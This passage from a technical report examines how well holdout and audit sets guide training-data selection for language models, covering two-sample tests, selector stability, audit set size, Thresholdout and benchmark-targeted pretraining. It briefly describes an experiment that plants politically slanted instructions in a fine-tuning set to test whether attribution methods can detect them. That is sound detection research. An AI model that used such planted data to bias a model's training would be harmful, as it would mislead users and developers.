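Neither split-half check uses any data from deployment. If the assistant or a similar service is already running, a developer can compare its inputs directly with those in the holdout set. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse a method that needs no labels on the deployment inputs:

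1. Take equal numbers of holdout and deployment inputs, and mark each with the set it came from.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict which set an input came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with guessing, which gives 50% on average with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test inputs.

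If the classifier's accuracy is too high to be luck, the two sets differ. The examples it classifies correctly with the most confidence then show how they differ. On the helpline, these might be calls that leave out half the facts, which would suggest that the holdout questions are too tidy.

A classifier that does no better than guessing is much weaker evidence. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the approximate probability that the test detects a real difference:

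$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} - \epsilon^2}}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the classifier's true accuracy minus one half, $\alpha$ is the accepted false alarm rate, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Even the best possible classifier has a low $\epsilon$ if the two sets mostly overlap. Its accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance between them. If the holdout set lacks a kind of case that makes up 10% of deployment but otherwise matches deployment, that accuracy is 55%. The table gives the chance of detecting each of three mismatches with this classifier and $\alpha$ = 5%. Half of the inputs go to training the classifier, so 50 holdout inputs and 50 deployment inputs leave 50 for the test.

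| Mismatch | Best accuracy | 50 holdout examples | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% refusals instead of 40% | 65% | 69% | over 99% | over 99% |
| A 10% kind missing | 55% | 17% | 41% | 94% |
| A 1% kind missing | 50.5% | 6% | 7% | 9% |

With 50 examples, the test fails five times out of six to detect that a kind of example that should make up 10% of the data is missing. If the missing kind should make up only 1%, the chance of detecting its absence is barely above the false alarm rate, even with 1,000 examples.

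A real classifier does worse because it has to learn the difference from 50 training inputs. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls such tests unsuitable for small datasets for this reason, and adds that counting correct answers reduces their power further. With 50 test inputs, requiring 31 correct answers would give a false alarm rate of 6%. The developer therefore has to require 32, which lowers the rate to 3.2% but makes real differences harder to detect.

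The test works well when the difference is large. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to compare research papers from different fields. With 216 test examples, it distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning every time.

With enough data, the test also detects harmless differences. A classifier may separate holdout questions from live ones by their punctuation, a difference that probably has little effect on which training data would help. The test also uses only inputs, so it cannot detect wrong or outdated answers, such as last year's tax thresholds.

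### Changing everything except the holdout set

Low overlap between halves suggests that the holdout set is too small, but the selector itself may be unstable. To check for instability, a developer can keep the holdout set fixed and repeat the selection with different warmup data or a new random seed.

LESS scores candidates using a model that has first trained on part of the pool, called the warmup data. Yang and colleagues ran it with six sets of warmup data, keeping the pool, the holdout set and the scoring rule the same. The top 500 candidates from any two runs overlapped by between 7% and 67%, with a median of 42%. Training on the selected data gave TyDiQA scores from 57.4 to 62.6. Training on the full pool gave 62.3, so with the worst set of warmup data, selection lowered the score by about five points.

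A second experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared random warmup data with data from a single cluster or source. The table shows the average overlap between two selections of the top 5%. An overlap of 5% would be expected by chance. Dolly and Flan V2 are collections of instructions.

| Pool and target | Random warmup data | Data from one cluster or source |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly, TyDiQA | 65% | 24% |
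| Flan V2, TyDiQA | 46% | 31% |
| Four sources, TyDiQA | 51% | 21% |
| Four sources, MMLU | 41% | 11% |
| Four sources, BBH | 42% | 10% |

Even with random warmup data, about half of the selection typically changed between runs. Training fewer parameters during warmup made the selection more stable. With the smallest possible LoRA adapter, the overlap on Dolly rose from 65% to 90% for random data and from 24% to 61% for clusters.

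These figures change how to read a split-half result. Suppose the two halves of the helpline set share 19% of their candidates. The developer can run one half twice with different warmup data. If those two runs share 90%, the disagreement between halves comes from the calls, and more calls should help. If they share only 20%, the selector is the main problem, and averaging scores from several warmup runs is a better use of time than collecting more calls.

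Influence scores also depend on randomness during training. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of two images of the same class. An image scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

They also point out that an average score can leave out information a developer needs. Suppose removing one example raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 point in only one run out of ten. Both removals have the same average effect. A developer who trains once should remove the first example, but one who trains many times and keeps the best model should remove the second.

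Panda and colleagues therefore treat influence as a hypothesis test. They ask how easily an observer could tell training runs that included an example from runs that left it out. They show that when training consists of many similar steps, the answer approaches a single number, $\mu$, the distance between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1. At $\mu = 0$ the runs are indistinguishable, and at $\mu = 2$ the observer would be right 84% of the time. Negative values mean the example has the opposite effect.

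Retraining hundreds of times would take too much computation, so f-INE estimates $\mu$ from one training run. At many points during the run, it measures how closely the gradient of a test example aligns with the gradients of a random batch, with and without the training example being scored. It then compares the two full distributions of these measurements, whereas LESS uses only an average.

To test the method, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to a clean fine-tuning dataset, and did the same for abortion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with three random seeds. Relative to their average size, f-INE scores varied 64% less between seeds than LESS scores. The top 20% of f-INE scores for Biden included more than 60% of the slanted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS.

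That experiment looked for examples behind a known behaviour and did not train a new model on selected data. More stable scores make a selection easier to reproduce, even when it is wrong. If the holdout set contains the wrong dose of a drug, a perfectly stable selector will favour the same harmful candidates in every run.

### What to put in an audit set

The checks so far can reveal faults in the holdout set but cannot show that the trained model is any better. For that, the developer needs an audit set drawn from different sources. If the helpline's holdout calls came from one office last year, the audit set could use this month's calls from several offices, together with complaints about past answers. Someone who did not write the holdout answers should write or check the audit answers, to avoid repeating mistakes.

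The audit set should include kinds of cases that the holdout set lacks, such as harmful requests that the assistant should refuse. The developer should report results for each kind separately as well as on average. The developer must also remove near-copies of audit items from the candidate pool, since the model could otherwise learn the answers to those items during training.

The selected model's score means little without three others for comparison:

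- **The untrained model** shows whether fine-tuning helped at all. Nayak and colleagues note that papers on data selection often leave it out.
- **A model trained on a random selection of equal size** separates the benefit of choosing examples from the benefit of training on any examples from the pool.
- **A model trained on the full pool** shows whether leaving data out was a good idea.

Results from Yang and colleagues illustrate why all three are necessary. The figures are averages for Llama-3.2-3B over four candidate pools, and the test questions come from the same benchmarks as the holdout examples.

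| | MMLU | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56.2 | 42.0 |
| Random 5% of the pool | 55.7 | 48.1 |
| Full pool | 54.4 | 52.0 |
| 5% chosen by TACS | 56.1 | 60.9 |

TACS beat random selection and the full pool on both tests. On TyDiQA it also raised the untrained model's score by 19 points. On MMLU, however, the untrained model did just as well, which a comparison with random selection alone would not have shown.

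Every model in the comparison should be trained with the same settings and several random seeds. In the same experiments, the TyDiQA scores of models trained on LESS selections had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.6 points across three seeds, depending on the pool. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points, which a larger audit set doesn't reduce.

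### Reading the holdout and audit results together

Comparing the selected model with the random-selection model on both the holdout set and the audit set gives four possible outcomes.

| Holdout set | Audit set | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The benefit carries over to other sources | Look for kinds of case that got worse |
| Better | No better | Different source, wrong labels or overfitting | Test on fresh examples from the holdout source |
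| No better | No better | Poor scores, an unsuitable pool or a model with little left to learn | Check the selector and the pool |
| No better | Better | Chance, or a holdout measure that misses the benefit | Repeat on new audit items |

A model can score better on both sets and still get worse on one type of prompt. In the example of advice and refusals, an audit set with 90% advice would show an overall gain even if refusals got worse, so the developer has to check the refusal score separately.

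When only the holdout result improves, the cause is one of the three gaps from the beginning of the report, and two more tests can tell them apart. The developer first collects new examples from the holdout source and checks their answers carefully. If the selected model does better on these examples but not on the audit set, the holdout source differs from deployment.

If it does no better on the new examples, the developer should correct any wrong labels in the original holdout set and measure again. If the gain disappears, it came from the wrong labels, but if it remains, it probably came from overfitting to the original holdout examples.

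If the audit result improves but the holdout result does not, the selection may have helped by accident. Random selections differ in quality, so the selection needs to be compared with several of them. The two measures may also disagree, for example if the developer measures loss on the holdout set and correct answers on the audit set. Either way, the result gives no reason to trust the holdout set for the next selection.

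A developer who can do several short training runs can get more detail by training on candidates from different parts of the ranking. Yang and colleagues did this with Dolly and TyDiQA, using seven bands that each held 5% of the pool. The untrained model scored 42.0.

| Band, from the highest scores down | TyDiQA score after training |
|---|---|
| 0–5% | 63.6 |
| 15–20% | 58.2 |
| 30–35% | 55.5 |
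| 47.5–52.5% | 43.8 |
| 65–70% | 37.5 |
| 80–85% | 42.3 |
| 95–100% | 27.3 |

The results fall almost steadily from the top band to the bottom, and the lowest band makes the model much worse. The test questions came from the same benchmark as the holdout set, so this pattern shows that the selector works as intended. Scoring the same seven models on an audit set would also test whether the holdout set is a good guide to deployment. If the audit scores stayed flat from the top band to the bottom, the ranking would have no value for deployment, and if they rose, selection would be doing harm.

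### How large the audit set has to be

An audit set has to measure a difference between models, which takes far more examples than guiding a selection. The number depends on $\delta$, the smallest change in accuracy worth detecting, and on $d$, the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Items on which both succeed or both fail carry no information about which model is better. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of items is roughly

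$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Detecting a 3-point change between two models that disagree on 20% of items requires 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.03², or about 1,740 items.

| Change to detect | Models disagree on 10% | Models disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
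| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 10 points | 80 | 160 |

Both models have to answer the same items. If each had its own audit set and scored around 70%, detecting a 3-point change would take about 3,660 items per model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) makes the same point about machine-learning competitions, where the leading entries tend to fail on the same examples.

These numbers apply separately to each result the developer wants to rely on. If only 50 of 1,740 items are about identity fraud, the audit can reliably detect a change in the fraud score only when it is at least about 18 points. Detecting a large loss takes fewer items. If refusals get worse by 20 points and the models disagree on 20% of the harmful requests, about 40 harmful requests are enough.

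Testing many kinds of case also produces more false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by ten, keeps that chance below 5% but requires about 1.7 times as many items per kind. Blum and Hardt applied the correction to the ten leading entries in a competition on photo quality, using 8,400 test examples. Only two of the other nine entries differed significantly from the leader, so most of the order at the top could have been due to chance.

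### How repeated use wears out an audit set

An audit set gives an unbiased result for a model if it was not used to choose that model. If the developer tests 20 variants on it and releases the one with the best score, the audit set becomes another holdout set. With 1,740 items and 20% disagreement, each comparison with a reference model has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 variants will appear about 2 points better than the reference even if all of them are equally good.

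Combining the changes that helped makes the bias grow faster. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack on a competition's public ranking. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers and 400 random submissions, the vote should score about 57%, although it is no better than a coin flip on new data. A developer who tries many selection settings and combines the ones that raised the audit score does something similar without meaning to.

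Dwork and colleagues designed the Thresholdout algorithm to let an analyst reuse a protected set many times. It compares estimates from that set with estimates from another source and reveals as little as possible about the protected set. In data selection, the audit set would be the protected set, and the holdout set could supply the other estimates.

The developer chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

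1. Add noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$ to get a working threshold.
2. When the developer asks for a model's accuracy, stop if the budget is used up.
3. Otherwise, compute the accuracy on both sets and draw new noise of scale $4\sigma$.
4. If the difference between the two accuracies is no larger than the working threshold plus this noise, report the holdout accuracy.
5. If it is larger, report the audit accuracy plus noise of scale $\sigma$, reduce the budget by one, and draw a new working threshold.

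Suppose $T$ is 4 points and the noise is small. A model scores 80% on the holdout set and 79% on the audit set, so the developer sees 80% and learns only that the two scores are close. Another model scores 80% on the holdout set but 70% on the audit set, so the developer sees a figure near 70% and the budget falls by one.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on the coin-flip data described earlier, where ordinary reuse of the holdout set made a worthless classifier appear 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true 50%. In a second test, 20 of the 10,000 attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

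The formal guarantee needs far more data than those experiments used. The theorem requires about 55 million protected examples to answer 100 questions to within 5 points of the truth, with a budget of 10 and a 5% risk of failure. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000, with less noise than the proof requires, and say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use. No useful guarantee or experiment covers an audit set of a few hundred items.

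The budget also runs out quickly if the holdout and audit sets come from different sources, because almost every model's accuracy may then differ between the two sets by more than the threshold. A developer who expects a mismatch would do better to compute the provisional estimates on a second sample from the audit sources.

The Ladder is a simpler method that reports a new score only if a model beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This keeps the developer from using small chance improvements to guide later changes. One version has no settings to choose and uses a margin of one standard error of the difference between the two models, which is about 1.1 points if they disagree on 20% of 1,740 items. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real competition entries through this version, the final ranking hardly changed.

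The Ladder tracks only the best result so far, so it doesn't show how much worse a rejected model is or which kinds of cases it fails on. It also gives less protection if several teams share one audit set and each receives its own scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. By the same reasoning, ten cooperating teams may need ten times as many examples.

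Thresholdout and the Ladder guard against overfitting from reuse, but their guarantees assume that the protected examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest. Neither algorithm can detect an audit set drawn from the wrong distribution. If the audit set had the same share of advice requests as the holdout set in the earlier example, both would confirm the misleading gain, because the gain is real on that mix of requests.

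A developer with a small audit set can instead leave part of it unused until the final decision and record every use of the rest. Regularly adding recent deployment cases replaces overused items and keeps the set current as requests change.

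## What tests beyond the holdout distribution have found

The fine-tuning experiments in this section all tested models on new examples from the same source or benchmark as the holdout set. The best evidence about other data comes from pretraining, where one study scored models on dozens of benchmarks that were not used to select the training data.

### New examples from the holdout source

Zhang and colleagues compared in-context reweighting with ordinary training in four language models with three to eight billion parameters. The win rates given earlier for Alpaca, UltraFeedback and the baking forum all come from test examples in the same dataset as the holdout set. The same is true of their fourth dataset, questions from Yahoo users, where reweighting won 79% to 85% of comparisons. Its holdout and test sets each held 3,000 questions about sports. Each Yahoo question is labeled by subject,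 so Zhang and colleagues could easily have tested the same models on other subjects, but they report results only for sports. The judging also rewarded imitation of format, because GPT-4o's instructions covered length and style as well as content.

The advantage was smaller when Zhang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model instead of all its parameters. The win rates were 56% to 72%, compared with 63% to 85% for full training.

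Jain and colleagues tested a different gap, between the training pool and the target collection. They used three collections of instructions, and in two of their five set-ups the pool contained nothing from the target collection. Useful examples had to come from other collections, which is a realistic difficulty. But the holdout and test examples were drawn at random from the same collection, so there was no mismatch between them.

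### Using the holdout set only for scoring

In the main sports experiment, the only sports questions in the training data were the holdout examples, so reweighting could have helped just by giving those examples more weight. To check, Zhang and colleagues removed them from training and used them only to score the other candidates. The win rate over ordinary training was then 89% for LLaMA-3-8B and 87% for Qwen-3-8B, slightly higher than the 85% and 83% in the main experiment.

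Both versions got worse after losing their only sports examples, but the ordinarily trained models got worse by more, so the higher win rates don't mean that the reweighted models had improved. The perplexities show this. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Training data | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
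|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, equal weights | 26.77 | 22.44 |
| Other subjects, in-context weights | 14.05 | 13.29 |
| Other subjects plus holdout set, equal weights | 16.71 | 13.04 |
| Other subjects plus holdout set, in-context weights | 11.23 | 10.30 |
| Holdout set alone | 12.40 | 11.92 |

Reweighting cut the perplexity by almost half, even though the training data contained no sports questions. The selector found something in the other subjects that was useful for answering sports questions, perhaps a similar length or tone.

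However, training on the 3,000 sports examples alone worked better than reweighting a pool about thirty times as large that lacked them. For Qwen, even adding them to ordinary training gave slightly lower perplexity than reweighting without them. Combining the examples with reweighting worked best, and the resulting answers beat those of the model trained on the holdout set alone in 58% and 57% of comparisons.

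Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is fairer to compare losses. From the first row of the table to the fourth, the loss falls by 0.87 for LLaMA and 0.78 for Qwen. Training on the holdout set alone achieves 89% and 81% of that reduction on the holdout distribution. The pool might have helped the models stay good at other subjects, which would be a better reason to use it, but nobody measured this.

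The comparison would probably look different for a very small holdout set, because nine examples can guide a selector to useful data but are too few to replace it.

Hard selection gave a less favourable result. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the top 5% of candidates, perplexity on sports, the holdout's subject, was 18.91 for LLaMA and 17.03 for Qwen. With the top 5% chosen by LESS, it was 20.55 and 17.24. If these runs used the same training data as the main experiment, both selectors did worse even on sports than ordinary training on all the data, which gave 16.71 and 13.04.

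### Benchmarks that check whether the answer is right

Nayak and colleagues ran a harder test, because their benchmarks check answers rather than resemblance to a reference text. They selected between 500 and 10,000 training examples from Tulu V2, a pool of about 198,000. They repeated the work with a second pool and used five models in total.

| Benchmark | Holdout examples | Test questions | Holdout examples in each test prompt |
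|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 81 | 6,511 | 3 |
| Codex (programming) | 16 | 148 | None |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8 | 1,319 | 8 |
| TyDiQA (multilingual questions) | 9 | 5,077 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 70 | 12,032 | None |

The test data are still very close to the holdout data. Each holdout set comes from the same benchmark as its test, and for three benchmarks the test prompts include holdout examples as demonstrations. If selection fails here, a mismatch of subject or format is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

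With Llama-2-7B and the first pool, gradient-based selection by the round-robin rule gave the lowest holdout loss on all five tasks but the best test scores on only three (BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro). On GSM8K, comparing examples by the language model's internal activations gave the best test scores at every budget. On Codex, randomly selected data were competitive at the larger budgets.

Part of the discrepancy may come from overfitting, because the holdout loss covers the same 8 to 81 examples that guided the selection. A selector can find data that fit eight mathematics problems very well but don't help with the other 1,319. The difference between loss and exact answers, discussed earlier, is another possible cause. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

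The results close to the selection cut-off are more troubling. Nayak and colleagues took the tenth of the pool nearest to the holdout set, split it into ten bands by distance, and trained on 500 examples from each. With gradient-based distances, the holdout loss still rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest, but test performance was similar across the bands.

Another experiment also found that more faithful gradients, computed by the model that will train on the data, did not reliably lead to better test scores. It used gradients from smaller models to select training data for Llama-2-7B. Data selected by two SmolLM models with 135 million parameters matched or beat random data on every task, and sometimes beat data selected by Llama-2-7B itself. Data selected by Pythia, a model of similar size, did no better than random data on several tasks.

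### When the pool or the model changes

For the second pool, Nayak and colleagues randomly sampled 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection that covers mathematics, programming, several languages and safety-related behaviour. Gradient-based distance still predicted the holdout loss, but gradient-based selection largely lost its advantage in test scores. Selection by activations or by a sentence encoder did as well or better on BBH, programming and mathematics. Gradient-based selection was still consistently better only on TyDiQA.

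The ranking of the rules for picking candidates also depended on the pool. With the first pool, round-robin did best at small budgets and the rules based on optimal transport did best at large ones. With the second pool, no rule had a consistent lead. Published results on one pool would therefore have given a developer little assurance about how a method would perform on another, even with the same holdout set and test.

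Distance from the holdout set also predicted BBH and Codex scores less well for SmolLM3 and Qwen3 than for Llama-2-7B. SmolLM3 and Qwen3 are newer models and had already trained on a great deal of text.

Random selection was often competitive at larger budgets in both pools. Nayak and colleagues attribute this partly to the quality of the pools, since careful selection helps less when most candidates are already good. The holdout set would probably be more useful with a noisier pool, as in the GSM8K experiment with deliberately corrupted solutions.

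Example length may also have affected the comparison. At a budget of 10,000 examples, gradient-based selection tended to pick shorter examples than the other two methods did, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that the longer examples helped those methods catch up. Because the same number of examples can contain different amounts of text, some of the difference attributed to the choice of data may come from its quantity.

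The round-robin rule and the activation-based representation come from Ivison and colleagues (2025), who selected 10,000 examples from Tulu V2. Nayak and colleagues describe the earlier results as strong across tasks. In the later tests, the same combination did best on GSM8K, but its holdout loss was sometimes higher than with random data. Good results with one method therefore don't show that holdout loss is a good general guide to useful training data.

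Nayak and colleagues combined the holdout sets of all five tasks to make a single selection for Llama-3.2-3B, and the results were close to those of the separate selections. This is encouraging for developers with several targets, but the experiment did not test any task left out of the combined holdout set.

### Aiming pretraining data at ten benchmarks or at 39 others

A test on tasks outside the target set comes from Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They trained language models from scratch on web documents chosen for their similarity to benchmark examples. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), works in four steps:

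1. Compute embeddings for the benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million documents.
2. Rank the documents by similarity to each benchmark example, and give every document the best rank it gets from any of them.
3. Train a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and use it to score the rest of the pool.
4. Keep the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of the pool's text.

The researchers ran BETR with two targets: Core, ten standard benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense and language understanding, and Noncore, 39 benchmarks that don't overlap with Core. They also compared BETR with DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter that selects text resembling instruction data and explanations from a Reddit forum. The table shows average scores for models with seven billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the DCLM-RefinedWeb pool.

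| How the documents were chosen | Core: 10 benchmarks | Noncore: 39 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |

Aiming at Core gave the best scores of the three on Core and the worst on Noncore. The same reversal occurred with a second data pool. In the main comparison on Core, BETR aimed at those benchmarks matched the best existing filters using 35% to 55% as much computation. A developer who looked only at Core would have seen this large improvement but missed the weak results on Noncore.

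The loss probably came from gaps in coverage, because the ten target benchmarks omitted kinds of task that the other 39 measured. Sampling noise can hardly explain it, since the selector had more than 14,000 target examples. Wrong labels are also an unlikely cause, because BETR matches texts by similarity and doesn't depend much on which answer is right.

Whether the narrow target pays off depends on how the model will be used. Compared with DCLM-Baseline, aiming at Core gains 1.7 points on Core and loses 2.1 on Noncore. If a share $w$ of deployment resembles Core and the rest resembles Noncore, the narrow target is better when

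$$1.7\,w > 2.1\,(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ has to be above about 55%. This treats a point on either group as equally valuable, which may not be true of a real product.

When BETR was aimed at Noncore, it chose documents using all the available examples from those benchmarks, including test examples, so its score of 46.4 is not a result on unseen examples. This probably matters little for the comparison, because in a smaller experiment, choosing documents by test examples instead of separate training examples changed the Core average by only 0.1 points.

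DCLM-Baseline may also have had an advantage on the 39 Noncore benchmarks. They come from DCLM's own evaluation suite, and its developers compared different kinds of positive examples by their benchmark results, so some of these benchmarks may have influenced the filter. The 2.1-point deficit measures how far selection aimed at Core fell behind a filter with broader influences. It doesn't establish that selection did worse on Noncore than leaving the pool unfiltered.

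### What the broad target missed

BETR aimed at Noncore gives the cleanest result on the ten Core benchmarks, because no Core example guided its selection. It raised the average from 63.3 for the unfiltered pool to 65.0. A broad target can therefore help with tasks it doesn't include, although the advantage over DCLM-Baseline was only 0.2 points in this pool and 0.7 in the second.

The results were uneven across benchmarks. MMLU scores rose by 8.5 points, which accounts for half of the average gain. Scores fell by 2.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, and by 1.3 points on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. The changes were similar in the second pool, where MMLU rose by 7.9 points, HellaSwag fell by 2.2 and PIQA fell by 1.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even with 39 benchmarks in the target, selection reduced performance on some tasks outside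 it.

Mizrahi and colleagues added the 39 benchmarks to the target one at a time, in two random orders, and tested each resulting model on Core. Performance didn't improve between one benchmark and five, but it then rose reliably as they added more. A developer who broadens a holdout set from one source to three or four therefore shouldn't assume that it now generalises.

The kind of material mattered as well as its variety. In another comparison, Mizrahi and colleagues selected data by targeting supposedly high-quality sources instead of benchmarks.

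| Target | Core average |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 56.0 |
| GitHub | 52.3 |
| arXiv papers | 52.6 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.3 |
| Instruction data and Reddit explanations | 60.2 |
| Mathematics exercises | 60.4 |
| All of these sources together | 59.6 |
| The 39 Noncore benchmarks | 60.9 |

Using GitHub or research papers as the target for data selection gave worse results than no filtering, and using Wikipedia made no real difference. Good writing from a respected source is evidently a poor substitute for examples of the tasks a model will face. Combining all the sources also gave worse results than the best two on their own, so variety did not make up for unsuitable material.

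### The cost of a single target

Many fine-tuning experiments take the whole holdout set from one benchmark. Mizrahi and colleagues tested this choice in pretraining by targeting each of the ten Core benchmarks separately and evaluating every model on all ten. The benchmarks test different skills. For example, TriviaQA tests factual recall, and LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage. The models had seven billion parameters but trained on only 140 billion tokens.

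| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | LAMBADA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 68.2 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 | 58.7 |
| LAMBADA | 53.1 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 75.5 | 52.1 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 74.0 | 62.3 |

Each model in the first four rows did well on its own target, but some did very badly on other benchmarks. The model targeting HellaSwag scored 28.7 on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while the model targeting MMLU scored 53.0. The scale of the results suggests that the unfiltered average of 56.0 comes from the same training set-up. If so, five of the ten single targets led to a worse average than no filtering.

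Selecting data for one task also helped related tasks. Targeting ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, improved results on other knowledge tests. Targeting WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, gave a LAMBADA score of 75.7, as good as targeting LAMBADA itself. Benchmarks that look different can therefore benefit from the same training data, so how closely a test resembles the target is at best a rough guide to whether it will improve.

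The model aimed at the joint target ranked between first and fourth on every benchmark, but it lost some performance on each speciality. On TriviaQA, it scored 8.4 points lower than the model aimed at TriviaQA. A narrow holdout set may be the right choice for a product with one narrow task, but it is risky for a product with many tasks.

These losses are probably larger than fine-tuning would cause. In pretraining, a model learns nearly everything it knows from the selected documents, so it hardly develops a skill that they omit. A model being fine-tuned already has many skills and trains for a much shorter time. It can still lose some of those skills, but the size of the effect in these experiments doesn't apply to fine-tuning.

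Overlap in the selected documents gave little indication of which models would perform alike. DCLM-Baseline and BETR aimed at Noncore shared only 32% of their top documents, but the resulting models had almost the same averages on both groups of benchmarks. The two versions of BETR shared 47%, and their models differed more. This is another reason to be cautious about the split-half check.

### Mixing several narrow targets

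A later paper, *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), found that covering several targets is not enough if the selector combines them badly. Its selector, NAG, represents each text by the small set of neurons that respond to it most strongly, and gives priority to documents that activate the same neurons as the target examples. The experiments trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, a fifth of the available pool.

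The single-target runs trained a separate model for each of six benchmarks. The multi-target runs trained one model on a mixture that gave each benchmark an equal share of the selection budget. FineWeb-Edu, a filter for educational text that doesn't use target examples, served as a comparison.

| Selection method | Average on the six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 47.4% |
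| BETR, one model per target | 48.8% |
| NAG, one model per target | 49.8% |
| BETR, six targets mixed | 44.4% |
| NAG, six targets mixed | 48.5% |

The NAG figures use neurons from a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Mixing six targets lowered NAG's score by 1.3 points and BETR's by 4.4, which left BETR slightly below random selection. On TriviaQA, the BETR mixture scored 11.6%, against 15.6% for random data, even though TriviaQA examples had guided a sixth of the selection.

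The two studies combined their targets differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the good results for BETR's joint target. Mizrahi and colleagues put the examples from all ten benchmarks into one ranking and kept the top tenth. The later study made a separate, stricter selection for each benchmark, keeping about 3.3% of the pool each time, and merged the six selections without removing duplicates. A document close to several targets could therefore enter the mixture more than once, taking the place of other documents.

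Strict filtering may also have contributed to the BETR mixture's failure. With HellaSwag as the only target, BETR's score fell by about half a point as the later study filtered more strictly, while NAG's rose from 60.5% to 62.3% when the study kept 5% of the pool instead of 20%. But Mizrahi and colleagues found that small training runs do best when they keep only around the top 3%, and that larger ones benefit from keeping up to 30%. The later study's runs were small by this standard, so strictness alone doesn't explain why the BETR mixture failed.

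The two studies also differ in model size and pool, and neither isolates the effect of the mixing rule. Still, a developer who combines several holdout sets should test the combined selection, since good results for each set separately don't guarantee a good mixture.

FineWeb-Edu, the general filter, used no target examples but reached 32.8% on MMLU, more than either selector reached when aimed at MMLU itself. Adding its quality score to NAG's also raised the average above that of FineWeb-Edu alone. A general measure of quality can therefore supplement a holdout set, and it could limit the damage when the set is narrow.

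All six benchmarks in the multi-target runs were also targets, and the main comparison reports each single-target model's score only on the benchmark it was targeting. The study therefore adds evidence on combining targets but none on tasks outside the target set.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

The trade-off in the pretraining experiments involves abilities such as recalling facts and completing passages. In fine-tuning, a more serious problem would arise if a selector made a model look safer or better behaved on the holdout set but made it worse on other requests. The fine-tuning experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Nayak and colleagues neither show this nor rule it out. Their main tests measure closeness to reference answers, loss on the target collection, or success on reasoning, programming and knowledge benchmarks.

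Nayak and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning might amplify a model's existing biases or hurt its performance on unrelated tasks, and they recommend additional safety checks before deployment. Their second pool contains examples of safety-related behaviour, so it would suit such a check. A selector aimed at eight mathematics problems is not designed to keep those examples, while a random selection of the same size would keep them in roughly their original proportion. Counting the examples in both selections and testing both resulting models on harmful and harmless requests would show whether a gain in mathematics came with a loss of appropriate refusals.
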